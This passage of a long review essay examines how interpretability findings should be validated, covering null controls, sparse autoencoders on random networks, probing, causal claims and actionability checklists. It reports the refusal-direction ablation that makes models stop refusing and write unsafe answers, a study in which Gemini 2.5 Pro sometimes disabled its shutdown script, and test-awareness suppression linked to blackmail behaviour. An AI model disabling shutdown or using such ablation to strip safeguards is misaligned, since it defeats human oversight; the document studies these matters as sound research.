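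An ARENA organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants chose interpretability partly because they spent so much time around people who worked on it. Another reader thought interpretability was almost the only thing junior researchers could do productively. Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's reasoning, but he too thought from these numbers that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. The numbers describe beginners' interests a few months before the SAE boom, and Segerie was less sure that senior researchers were overdoing interpretability. By the time of the later review, ARENA and other programmes had broadened what they taught.

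The evidence about SAEs in particular is mostly opinion. Smith and colleagues say, as speculation, that the field had somewhat over-invested in them. They reason that so much effort made sense only if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability, which looked unlikely by March 2025. Tan describes a "bubble" in which people who worked on SAEs outside the big companies produced results that mattered mainly to one another. Tan also blames the six unproductive months on a lack of mentors, poor self-management and weak motivation, so they are not a reliable measure of how much time the method wasted. It also wasn't obvious at the time that SAEs were about to disappoint. Tan regretted leaving just as interpretability methods seemed to be starting to beat baselines, a few weeks before the large comparisons began to appear.

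A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* compares support for such work to industrial policy, in which a government subsidises a promising industry that cannot yet compete. Potts similarly argues that people who would rather improve models than analyse them should still hope that somebody else is doing the analysis. Both arguments support having some people work on a method before it can beat baselines, but neither helps to decide between twenty people and two hundred. That decision would require knowing how many researchers worked on SAEs in 2024 and what they would have done instead. The critics do not provide a count, and they disagree about the alternative. Segerie would have sent more of these researchers into AI governance, while Hendrycks and Hiscott would have kept them studying model internals with other methods.

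## Does descriptive work need controls of its own?

Researchers who don't claim their method is useful can fairly skip comparing it with prompting or logistic regression, but their description of the network could still be false. Interpretability methods can produce convincing descriptions of networks that have learned nothing, and researchers who never try their method on such a network have no way of noticing this.

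### The salmon in the scanner

The best-known warning comes from an experiment in 2009, when neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while asking it to judge the emotions of people in photographs. Their analysis found areas of its brain where activity appeared to predict those emotions.

A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so if they test 10,000 voxels, chance will give them about 500 significant ones. The salmon analysis had no correction for this. The usual one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 10,000 voxels would lower it from 0.05 to 0.000005.

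Interpretability researchers face the same risk whenever they search a large dictionary for a feature that correlates with a label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with its randomised BERT. The experimenters correlated every principal component of each layer's activations with whether a film review was positive. Some correlations passed the 5% threshold, though the experimenters expect that correcting for multiple comparisons would remove them.

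A statistical correction helps researchers judge whether a pattern is noise, but the patterns in an untrained network are often real. Researchers need a control comparison to catch these harder cases.

### Descriptions of untrained networks

Saliency maps failed a control in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps could still look plausible for networks with random weights. Even careful inspection of the original maps could not have revealed this.

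Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the normal models and on three untrained versions:

- In the first, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each original set of weights.
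- In the second, they did the same but kept the embeddings, the learned vectors that stand for each token at the input and output.
- The third was the model as it stood before its first training step.

They also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the word "cat" had a different vector each time it appeared. They expected to find no readable features under this condition.

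Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, a language model wrote a description based on passages that activated the feature. The language model was then shown passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and untrained networks overlapped, while scores for the scrambled input were close to chance.

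The untrained versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic, whose researchers ran the same kind of control in *Towards Monosemanticity* and found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. However, that clear difference did not carry over to models with many layers.

Heap and colleagues suggest why an untrained network might have readable features. Suppose that the vectors entering a layer are sparse combinations of many things in the text:

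x = Dz + noise

Here z is a long list, mostly zeros, of which things are present, and D holds a direction for each. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The multiplication changes the directions but not the list z, so an SAE can still find z. Real layers do more than multiply, and toy experiments suggested that a random network might make its input look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the input's sparsity or increasing it matters more. In either case, the SAE may describe the activations correctly while the researcher wrongly credits the features to training.

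The trained and untrained networks did differ in the variety of tokens their features responded to. In the untrained networks, features mostly responded to one token or a handful, however deep the layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues object to using a high average score as proof that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, but given this difference, they do not claim that SAEs find nothing there.

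### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and randomises parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains each feature's direction. The researchers fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

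The results below are for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features. The second column gives the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructed. The third gives the accuracy of a probe that used only the most relevant feature, where guessing would score 0.5. The last column measures whether researchers could use the features to edit one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

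| Version of the SAE | Reconstruction | Single-feature probe | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On an automated readability test much like Heap and colleagues', the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the version with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* overstates its results when it concludes in its abstract that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs. The comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

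The milder version is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training finds useful. In Gemma-2-2B's space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so allowing 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. The version with a completely fixed decoder is a cleaner control, and the trained SAE clearly outperforms it in reconstruction and editing.

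The probing result is the most damaging, because a dictionary of fixed random directions scored 0.69, against 0.72 for a trained one. The researchers think this happens because, among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept. This resembles the salmon's problem, except that the chosen feature may really track the concept in new text. Even so, that isn't evidence that the SAE has found a unit the model uses. Reporting only the 0.72 would give readers much too good an impression of the trained dictionary.

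### Twenty random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning such comparisons into a routine statistical test. The researcher chooses a kind of control, called a null, and runs the whole analysis on many examples of it. Different nulls preserve different properties, so they rule out different explanations.

| Null | What it keeps | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | That wording and architecture are enough to produce the finding |
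| Random layers with trained embeddings | The learned vector for each token | That the finding was already in the embeddings |
| One block of layers randomised | The rest of the trained network | That the block's training made no difference |
| Random rotation of the activations | All the information, but along different axes | That any set of axes would have looked as good |
| Partly trained network | Whatever the model learned early | That the structure was there before training finished |
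| Shuffled labels | The network and the text | That the classifier could have fitted any labels |

The right null depends on what is being tested. A rotation is a sensible null for a claim that individual neurons have meanings, because it mixes the neurons together. It is nearly useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction.

Suppose that a probe reaches some accuracy on the trained network. The researcher makes B null networks, trains a new probe on each, and calculates

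p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the trained network itself. With B = 20 there are 21 networks, and if training made no difference, the trained one would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. If it beats all 20 nulls, p is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. If one null does at least as well, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 nulls, the smallest possible p is about 0.0099.

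The experimenters tried this on three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks as nulls. The first probe used BERT's activations, averaged over each film review, to predict whether the review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The task was a poor test of what training had added, because averaged activations reveal a lot about which words a review contains, and a word like "dreadful" gives the answer away. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT has no representation of sentiment.

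The second probe identified parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple guess.

The third probe used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after random layers. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The model had therefore learned some geography beyond what was in its embeddings. But anyone who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed information to the layers that was mostly in the embeddings already.

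*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such tests need not take much compute, because several nulls take one run of the model or less and researchers can reuse stored activations. This is true of probes but less so of SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE. Those in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours each on one high-end graphics processor, so 20 nulls would take ten days on the same processor.

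Testing many places at once also requires more nulls. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and applies a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of about 0.004, which takes at least 239 nulls. For most published probes, running that many still takes only an afternoon.

### Controls that fit the claim

A result that beats a random-network baseline shows that training produced something, but the researcher may still have described it wrongly. Checking the description often requires a different control.

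In a common test of whether people understand a vision model's features, participants see the images that activate a feature most and least, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants would score 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because they could rule out an answer from the least activating images.

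An earlier study without a control for each model rated ResNet-50 easier to understand than ViT-B/32, by 83% to 80%. Comparing each model with its own control reverses the ranking, because ViT-B/32 scored about 27 points above its control and ResNet-50 about 23.

Claims about a component's function also need a control. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three mid-sized language models. In one of them, a Qwen model, switching off five heads damaged arithmetic with clock times far more than other abilities. Restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Information about the task could also be read from the heads. Many papers would conclude from these results alone that the heads select the operation.

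Quirke then copied the heads' activity from a prompt that asked for addition into a matching one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which alone would suggest that the heads carry the instruction to add. As a control, Quirke copied activity from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and the corresponding score rose by 1.338, so the heads seem to carry general context from the prompt rather than the operation itself. Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer in any. Other components might still carry the operation, but the usual evidence did not show that these heads did.

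Sometimes two descriptions fit a network equally well, and comparison with a random network can't distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. A network has an input X that is 0 or 1, two units A and B that both copy it, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher switches off B, finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and reports that A is the circuit. Another switches off A and reports B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, since they are the same size. To resolve the disagreement, the researchers have to set A to 1 while X is 0, and then do the same with B. The output changes both times, so both units belong in the description.

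### Comparing descriptions with simpler ones

A true description may still be needlessly complicated. The discussion of ARC's research ended in such a dispute, about whether SAE features are better than principal components. The defender of SAEs had expected principal components to be easier to understand, at least for the most important features, and thought the opposite result revealed something new about neural networks. The objector replied that someone who wanted to explain as much of a model as possible in a fixed amount of time might do better with principal components.

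The two were measuring different things. PCA can produce at most one component per activation dimension, or 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used an SAE with 73,728 features for that model. Each SAE feature is narrower, so it is easier to name but explains less. The objector expected both methods to score about zero if anyone measured how much of a model's performance the written explanations could reproduce.

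The random dictionaries weaken the defender's argument further. If features with nearly random directions are almost as readable as trained ones, sparsity may account for much of the trained features' advantage over principal components. The defender had allowed for something like this, saying the result might reveal more about what people find easy to interpret.

The simplest description uses the network's own neurons. Researchers had turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed nearly impossible to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported that roughly 90% of neurons in a modern model, Qwen3-32B, had one main job when each neuron's positive and negative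 activations were counted separately. About another 7% had two related jobs.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis from preliminary audits and warns that the number depends on what counts as one job. Two later studies make it more credible. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of the neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of untrained networks did well on a similar test, which is a reason not to rely on that figure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they switched a neuron off and put back activity simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, which is better evidence because it depends on what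 the neuron does for the model.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Its output explains this seemingly arbitrary mixture, because it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In a separate article, they tested neurons as tools and found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

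Some evidence points the other way. Tigges and colleagues reported that their model could lose the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations with only a 2.9% rise in loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons for each token, about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest needed. A description in terms of neurons might therefore have readable parts but too many of them for anyone to follow, which was also the objection to SAE features.

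Principal components, SAE features and neurons all describe activations as sums of directions, and researchers usually give each direction one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards a third, unrelated task. These results show that a label checked at one strength may be wrong at another. However, Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so directions found by ordinary methods may not be as changeable.

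If most neurons are readable, researchers spent several years building a complicated substitute for something they already had. Comparing SAE features with neurons requires no practical task, so an exemption from task baselines would not have excused anyone from doing it. Anthropic's researchers made the comparison in 2023 and found SAE features much more readable. Cammarata attributes the change since then to better tools and more modern models, which suggests that researchers have to repeat such comparisons as tools and models improve.

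### When a hypothesis becomes a finding

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework, on the grounds that the purpose of such work is "to generate hypotheses rather than to test them". This is reasonable because a researcher who looks through a thousand features in a morning can't run 20 nulls for each.

The exemption depends on the work's purpose, so it no longer applies once someone presents the result as a fact about the network. A researcher can publish "this feature may represent sarcasm" as a hypothesis, but "the model represents sarcasm with this feature" is a conclusion, even if it came from the same exploratory work. Readers can treat the hypothesis as a conclusion even though nobody has run another experiment.

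"Zoom In", which Cammarata wrote with Olah and others, described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and presented it as an example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misinterpreted the circuit, because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. A single striking circuit was worth reporting as a hypothesis, but it became part of the standard evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that belief was the main reason for building SAEs.

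Cammarata could be wrong about this, and researchers later gave other arguments for superposition. But the relevant check was available in 2020. The researchers used it on the curve detectors in the same article, where they looked at which later neurons used the detectors' output.

People who test tools also need controls, because a method can succeed at a task for reasons unrelated to its inventors' explanation. Farrell and colleagues showed this with random directions.

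Cammarata's essay is a fair use of the exemption, because Cammarata gives the 90% figure as a rough indication and asks readers not to rely on it too much. Anyone who cites the figure as an established measurement needs controls.

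## What evidence should a descriptive finding need, and what should a tool need?

Statisticians had to separate hypotheses from findings long before interpretability researchers did. In *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory*, Tukey (1980) pointed out that scientists get more of their ideas from earlier exploration than from flashes of inspiration. Exploratory analysis means looking through data, often in plots, for a question worth asking, while confirmatory analysis means following a plan to test a question already chosen. *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* (2018) quotes Tukey's view that neither is enough alone and that it would be "madness" to replace one with the other.

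Others have since asked researchers to say which kind of work they are reporting. Marcia McNutt, who edited the journal *Science*, distinguished studies that test hypotheses from studies that generate them. The blogger DTLR (2016) welcomed the distinction because the statistics in most papers make sense only if the researchers were testing a hypothesis. Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin, whom the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in *exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022), distinguish planned tests of hypotheses formed before the results from unplanned tests of hypotheses formed after them.

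Gelman points out in *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025) that people associate confirmation with p-values and exploration with graphs, although both are ways of checking a model. This is a good objection to labelling techniques as exploratory or confirmatory, since a graph can refute a hypothesis as well as suggest one. But a researcher who found a feature by browsing still needs to test it on new passages, whether with a graph or a p-value.

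These labels record when a researcher formed a hypothesis. Whether a task baseline is relevant depends instead on what the hypothesis is about. A researcher can plan a careful test of a claim that has no practical use, or find a useful filter by chance while browsing.

### Method and understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team divides research into contributions to method, which are insights into how best to solve a type of problem, and contributions to understanding, which are insights into a phenomenon. The team treats this as separate from whether a project is exploratory or focused. For example, debugging a safety problem in one model is focused work that yields understanding, while trawling through a large dataset can be exploratory work that yields a method.

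The team asks for baselines in the first case. In the second, it asks for tested, non-trivial predictions and wants the interpretation itself to matter for safety.

One of the team's own studies illustrates the standard for understanding. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did. The researchers concluded from its written reasoning that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

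This study had no rival method to beat, and the test could have failed. The result is evidence, at least in this setting, against the model having a drive to stay switched on that would override a clear order. It is weaker evidence that the model was confused, because a model that understood the conflict but put the maths first might also obey a clearer order.

The standard for understanding depends heavily on which predictions count as non-trivial. If a direction in a model's activations predicts refusal, almost anyone would guess that removing it might reduce refusals. A more demanding prediction is one that people would not have made, or would have got wrong, without the interpretation. So even the standard for understanding includes a comparison with what people would have expected anyway, but the team gives no way to measure those expectations.

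The team adds a qualification that means this standard would apply to few papers. It thinks safety-relevant contributions are mostly about method, because today's models are far from the future systems it worries about and most insights into them are not directly useful. It values these insights mainly as evidence that a method works, including Obeso and Ferrando's discovery of features for what a model knows. On that view, most papers that describe a current model would need a comparison with baselines.

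The qualification follows from the team's goal of preparing for future systems. Someone who studies networks out of scientific interest has no reason to accept it. Even in safety work it has clear exceptions, such as finding out why a model already in use resists shutdown.

### Three rungs of evidence

Google DeepMind's rule says little about how much a successful prediction establishes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, address this with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions into three rungs:

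- Association: does A go together with B?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
- Counterfactual: for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, a probe can read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues report that when other researchers removed the information such probes rely on, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed, which suggests that BERT made little use of it. The probe's accuracy therefore does not justify the common conclusion that BERT represents parts of speech.

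Evidence on the right rung can still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can determine it, apart from differences that don't matter for the question. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. A researcher can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them or weighing them, however carefully.

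### One direction, four claims

Refusal is a good test case because researchers' claims about it range from weak to strong. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They scaled the resulting vector, r, to length 1 to get a direction, r̂.

**Refusal can be decoded.** The weakest claim is that the direction predicts whether the model will refuse. A researcher can score each prompt by x · r̂, where x is the model's activations, and check the predictions on new prompts. In the notation of probability, the claim is that

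p(refusal | x · r̂) ≠ p(refusal)

This is a claim about association. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not justify saying that the model represents or computes refusal at this layer. The direction might track alarming words, or harmfulness, since models refuse most harmful requests. A careful test would include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues' work on the difference between harmfulness and refusal shows why this matters. A researcher who also wants to credit training with the result needs a null test.

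**Altering the direction changes refusal.** To test this, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the activations at every layer and every token:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

They ran the altered models on 100 harmful instructions. The original models had refused nearly all of them, and the altered ones refused less often and produced unsafe answers. The unsafe answers matter because a model that writes gibberish doesn't refuse either. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions.

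This evidence from intervention supports the claim that altering the direction changes refusal under the conditions tested. A comparison with random directions of the same size would check whether the particular direction matters. The effect may not carry over to a new kind of jailbreak.

A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as which change in activations would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that succeeded. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions, because the researcher has to work out what else determined the original outcome and hold it fixed. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, where a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and the random choices fixed. The difficulty returns when the claim is about the concept of refusal, because the researcher then has to decide which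 other activations should have changed along with it. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when such experiments answer counterfactual questions.

Arditi and colleagues described the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Calling it "the mechanism" is a stronger claim than saying that changing it has an effect, because it implies that the model normally produces refusals this way and that no other route does the same job.

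Later work has weakened this claim. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. The directions differed, though they were more alike for similar kinds of refusal. Steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, so someone who looked only at behaviour could have mistaken them for a single direction. Removing directions left other components of refusal in place.

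The claim that one direction can control refusal has held up much better than the claim that it is the only one. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have had to test different kinds of refusal and search for other directions that control refusal, but they would not have had to compare the direction with prompting.

**The direction is a better way to detect or control refusal.** This is the first of the four claims that needs a task baseline, and the right baseline depends on the job. People can detect a refusal by reading the model's reply, predict one by asking the model or training a classifier on the prompt text, and reduce refusals by changing the instructions or fine-tuning the model.

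| Claim about the direction | Evidence it needs | Is a task baseline relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal can be decoded from it | Correct predictions on new prompts, including harmful ones that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, plus a control for wording | No |
| Altering it changes refusal | Removing and adding it on new prompts, a comparison with random directions, and a check that the model still writes sensibly | No |
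| It is the mechanism of refusal | The evidence above, tests on other kinds of refusal, and a search for other directions or components that do the same job | No, but rival descriptions are |
| It is a better way to detect or control refusal | A comparison with asking, prompting, text classifiers or fine-tuning, on realistic prompts, including costs and side effects | Yes, for the first time |

The last claim, about usefulness, does not depend on the third. A researcher can establish usefulness without first proving that a description is correct, because usefulness is not a higher rung on Pearl's ladder.

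### What should "the mechanism" require?

The proposals differ most on the third claim. Arditi and colleagues did well by Google DeepMind's standard, because their experiment confirmed the non-obvious prediction that removing a single direction would disable most refusals. The same experiment could not establish a unique mechanism by Joshi and colleagues' standard, because it did not rule out other directions. A successful prediction is evidence that an interpretation captures something real, but several incompatible interpretations may make the same prediction.

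Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a requirement that is easier to meet. They don't ask researchers to rule out every alternative. They ask for five things:

1. The abstract states whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, it names the strategy for establishing one.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions behind the claim, with the reasons for believing them.
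4. For each core assumption, the authors provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is wrong, or a statement of what would count against it.
5. The authors explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu borrow this practice from economics, where researchers still argue about causes but expect each other to state their assumptions. For the refusal direction, these assumptions might include that removing the direction affects only refusal, that the model has no second route to refusal, and that the scoring method recognises every refusal. A reader in 2024 could then have seen that "the mechanism" depended on the second assumption, the one that later work challenged.

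Their slogan is "Validation is not identification", meaning that measuring what changed after an intervention does not explain why the change should count as evidence for one mechanism over another. They cite a 2024 study in which Makelov and colleagues altered what seemed to be the correct direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating a direction at right angles to it in the same small set of directions produced the same change.

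Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three criteria for interpretations meant for judging a model. An interpretation is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism across runs and in somewhat different conditions. It is predictive if researchers can use it to work out in advance what should happen in new situations, including where the model will fail. The paper cites a refusal feature that fell short on reproducibility because researchers had identified it with chat-formatted text and it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

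A hypothetical example shows why Lee and colleagues want all three. Suppose a translation model turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor", and a neuron seems responsible. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is guessing gender from a profession, or it might respond to men, in which case it may not be biased at all. Both interpretations are testable, and both hold up on any text that resembles the training data. Only text about a female doctor or a male teacher would show which is right, and a researcher needs to know that before trying to fix anything.

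Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three criteria. They rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive. They rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, because the features depend on the training data. Concept bottleneck models, which are trained to use concepts chosen by experts, are rated falsifiable but not predictive, and attention maps meet none of the criteria. These ratings are judgements made without a scoring procedure. They also apply to whole families of methods, although one sparse autoencoder paper can make a precise, testable claim while another makes a vague one. The criteria are more useful for judging individual claims.

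None of these three proposals requires a practical task. They also set a higher standard for descriptions than the strict baseline requirement does, because a steering vector could beat prompting without meeting any of them.

### What should a tool have to beat?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues come closest to setting a standard for tools in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done. They rate work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. A closing remark that a finding "could inform safety research" would score low on both.

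Their checklist asks researchers to define a goal, identify an audience, propose an action, try it out, and do so in realistic settings. It then gives four signs of success:

- The work beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning.
- The results hold across models and other variations of the setting.
- The intervention has the intended effect without damaging other abilities.
- The intended audience finds the explanations useful.

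Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". If a new SAE steers refusal better than every earlier SAE, they would ask whether it also does better than a well-written prompt or a small LoRA adapter. The *AxBench* results make this a reasonable demand.

"Better" still needs a definition. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that calls for practical work will stay ambiguous until researchers formalise what a concrete task is. Decision theory does this by specifying the available choices and the value of each outcome.

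For example, suppose a company wants to predict when its model will refuse a customer's request, so that a person can handle the request instead. Out of 100,000 requests, the model would refuse 1,000. A probe catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. A separate classifier catches 95% and wrongly flags 3%.

| Method | Missed refusals | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 200 | 990 |
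| Classifier | 50 | 2,970 |

The classifier catches 150 more refusals but raises 1,980 more false alarms, or about 13 for each extra catch. If the two methods cost the same to run, the classifier is better only when a missed refusal does the company more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. The company could not work this out from a paper that reported only a single accuracy score.

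Orgad and colleagues do not want to apply the checklist to everything. They say exploratory work is needed, and they mention a 2021 account that described part of a language model as a store of keys and values. It included no recommendation for any particular action, but within about a year other researchers were using it to edit facts in models. Orgad and colleagues still want people to track usefulness across the field, partly because they think reviewers accept papers on new methods that nobody has applied and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering".

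### Claims that fall between the two

The claim that a method finds a model's true features is both a description of the network and a recommendation of the method. Under Google DeepMind's rule, it counts as a contribution to method and needs a baseline. But a practical task is a poor test of the claim, because a method could find the true features and still do worse than prompting, or do well by finding directions that the model never uses.

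The bigger difficulty is that many sets of features may fit equally well. Apart from an offset, an SAE's reconstruction is W_dec z, its directions times its feature activations. For any invertible matrix A,

W_dec z = (W_dec A)(A⁻¹ z)

so a different set of directions, with different feature activations, gives exactly the same reconstruction. If one solution has a feature for speech and another for music, a second solution could blend the two. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, because most of them need more active features. But Joshi and colleagues point out that quite different sparse solutions can still score about the same.

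Experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. Lin and Liu describe work by Leask and colleagues, who compared SAEs of different sizes and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were absent from a smaller one. The smaller SAE may simply have had too little capacity to represent them. A more troubling finding is that features in the larger SAE could be broken down into combinations of other features, which leaves it unclear which, if any, are the basic units.

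Researchers who want to defend the claim could test their method on artificial data with known features, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did, and compare it with other ways of finding features. They could also check whether the data allows a unique answer. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training text, researchers can't tell from that text which of them a feature stands for. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of SAE that provably recovers the concepts that vary in its data, apart from their order and scale, if they vary enough. Showing that the model uses those concepts would still take an intervention.

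*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers who believe each network has one true explanation, even if they are right, still need evidence that singles it out. A researcher without such evidence can make the more modest claim that a method finds features people can read, and compare the method with reading individual neurons. A researcher who claims that the features help with monitoring should compare them with other monitors.

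Measurement tools are also hard to classify. For example, Anthropic's researchers used a vector to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Preferring another vector because it produced more misaligned behaviour would make no sense, since nobody knew the true rate and the vector itself might have caused the behaviour. Google DeepMind's team says that optimising for such an outcome would be actively bad. Researchers can compare vectors by how well they suppress the awareness, but several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. A baseline comparison on suppression would have ranked the vectors as equally good, although they led to different conclusions about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Choosing between them depends on correctly describing what each one does.

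### Is "descriptive" a loophole?

If descriptions don't have to beat baselines, researchers with a weak tool have an incentive to call it a description. Lin and Liu acknowledge a similar problem with their own proposed rule. It applies only to papers that use causal language, so authors can avoid it by presenting their claims as descriptive.

Lin and Liu use "descriptive" to mean a claim about association only. An author who replaces "this is the mechanism of refusal" with "this direction correlates with refusal" is making a weaker claim, so it is fair to ask for less evidence. Readers lose only a claim that the author could not support. The arrangement fails if a paper makes the weaker claim in its methods section and the stronger one in its title, which is why Lin and Liu want the abstract to commit to one or the other. Audits of published claims can check whether authors do so.

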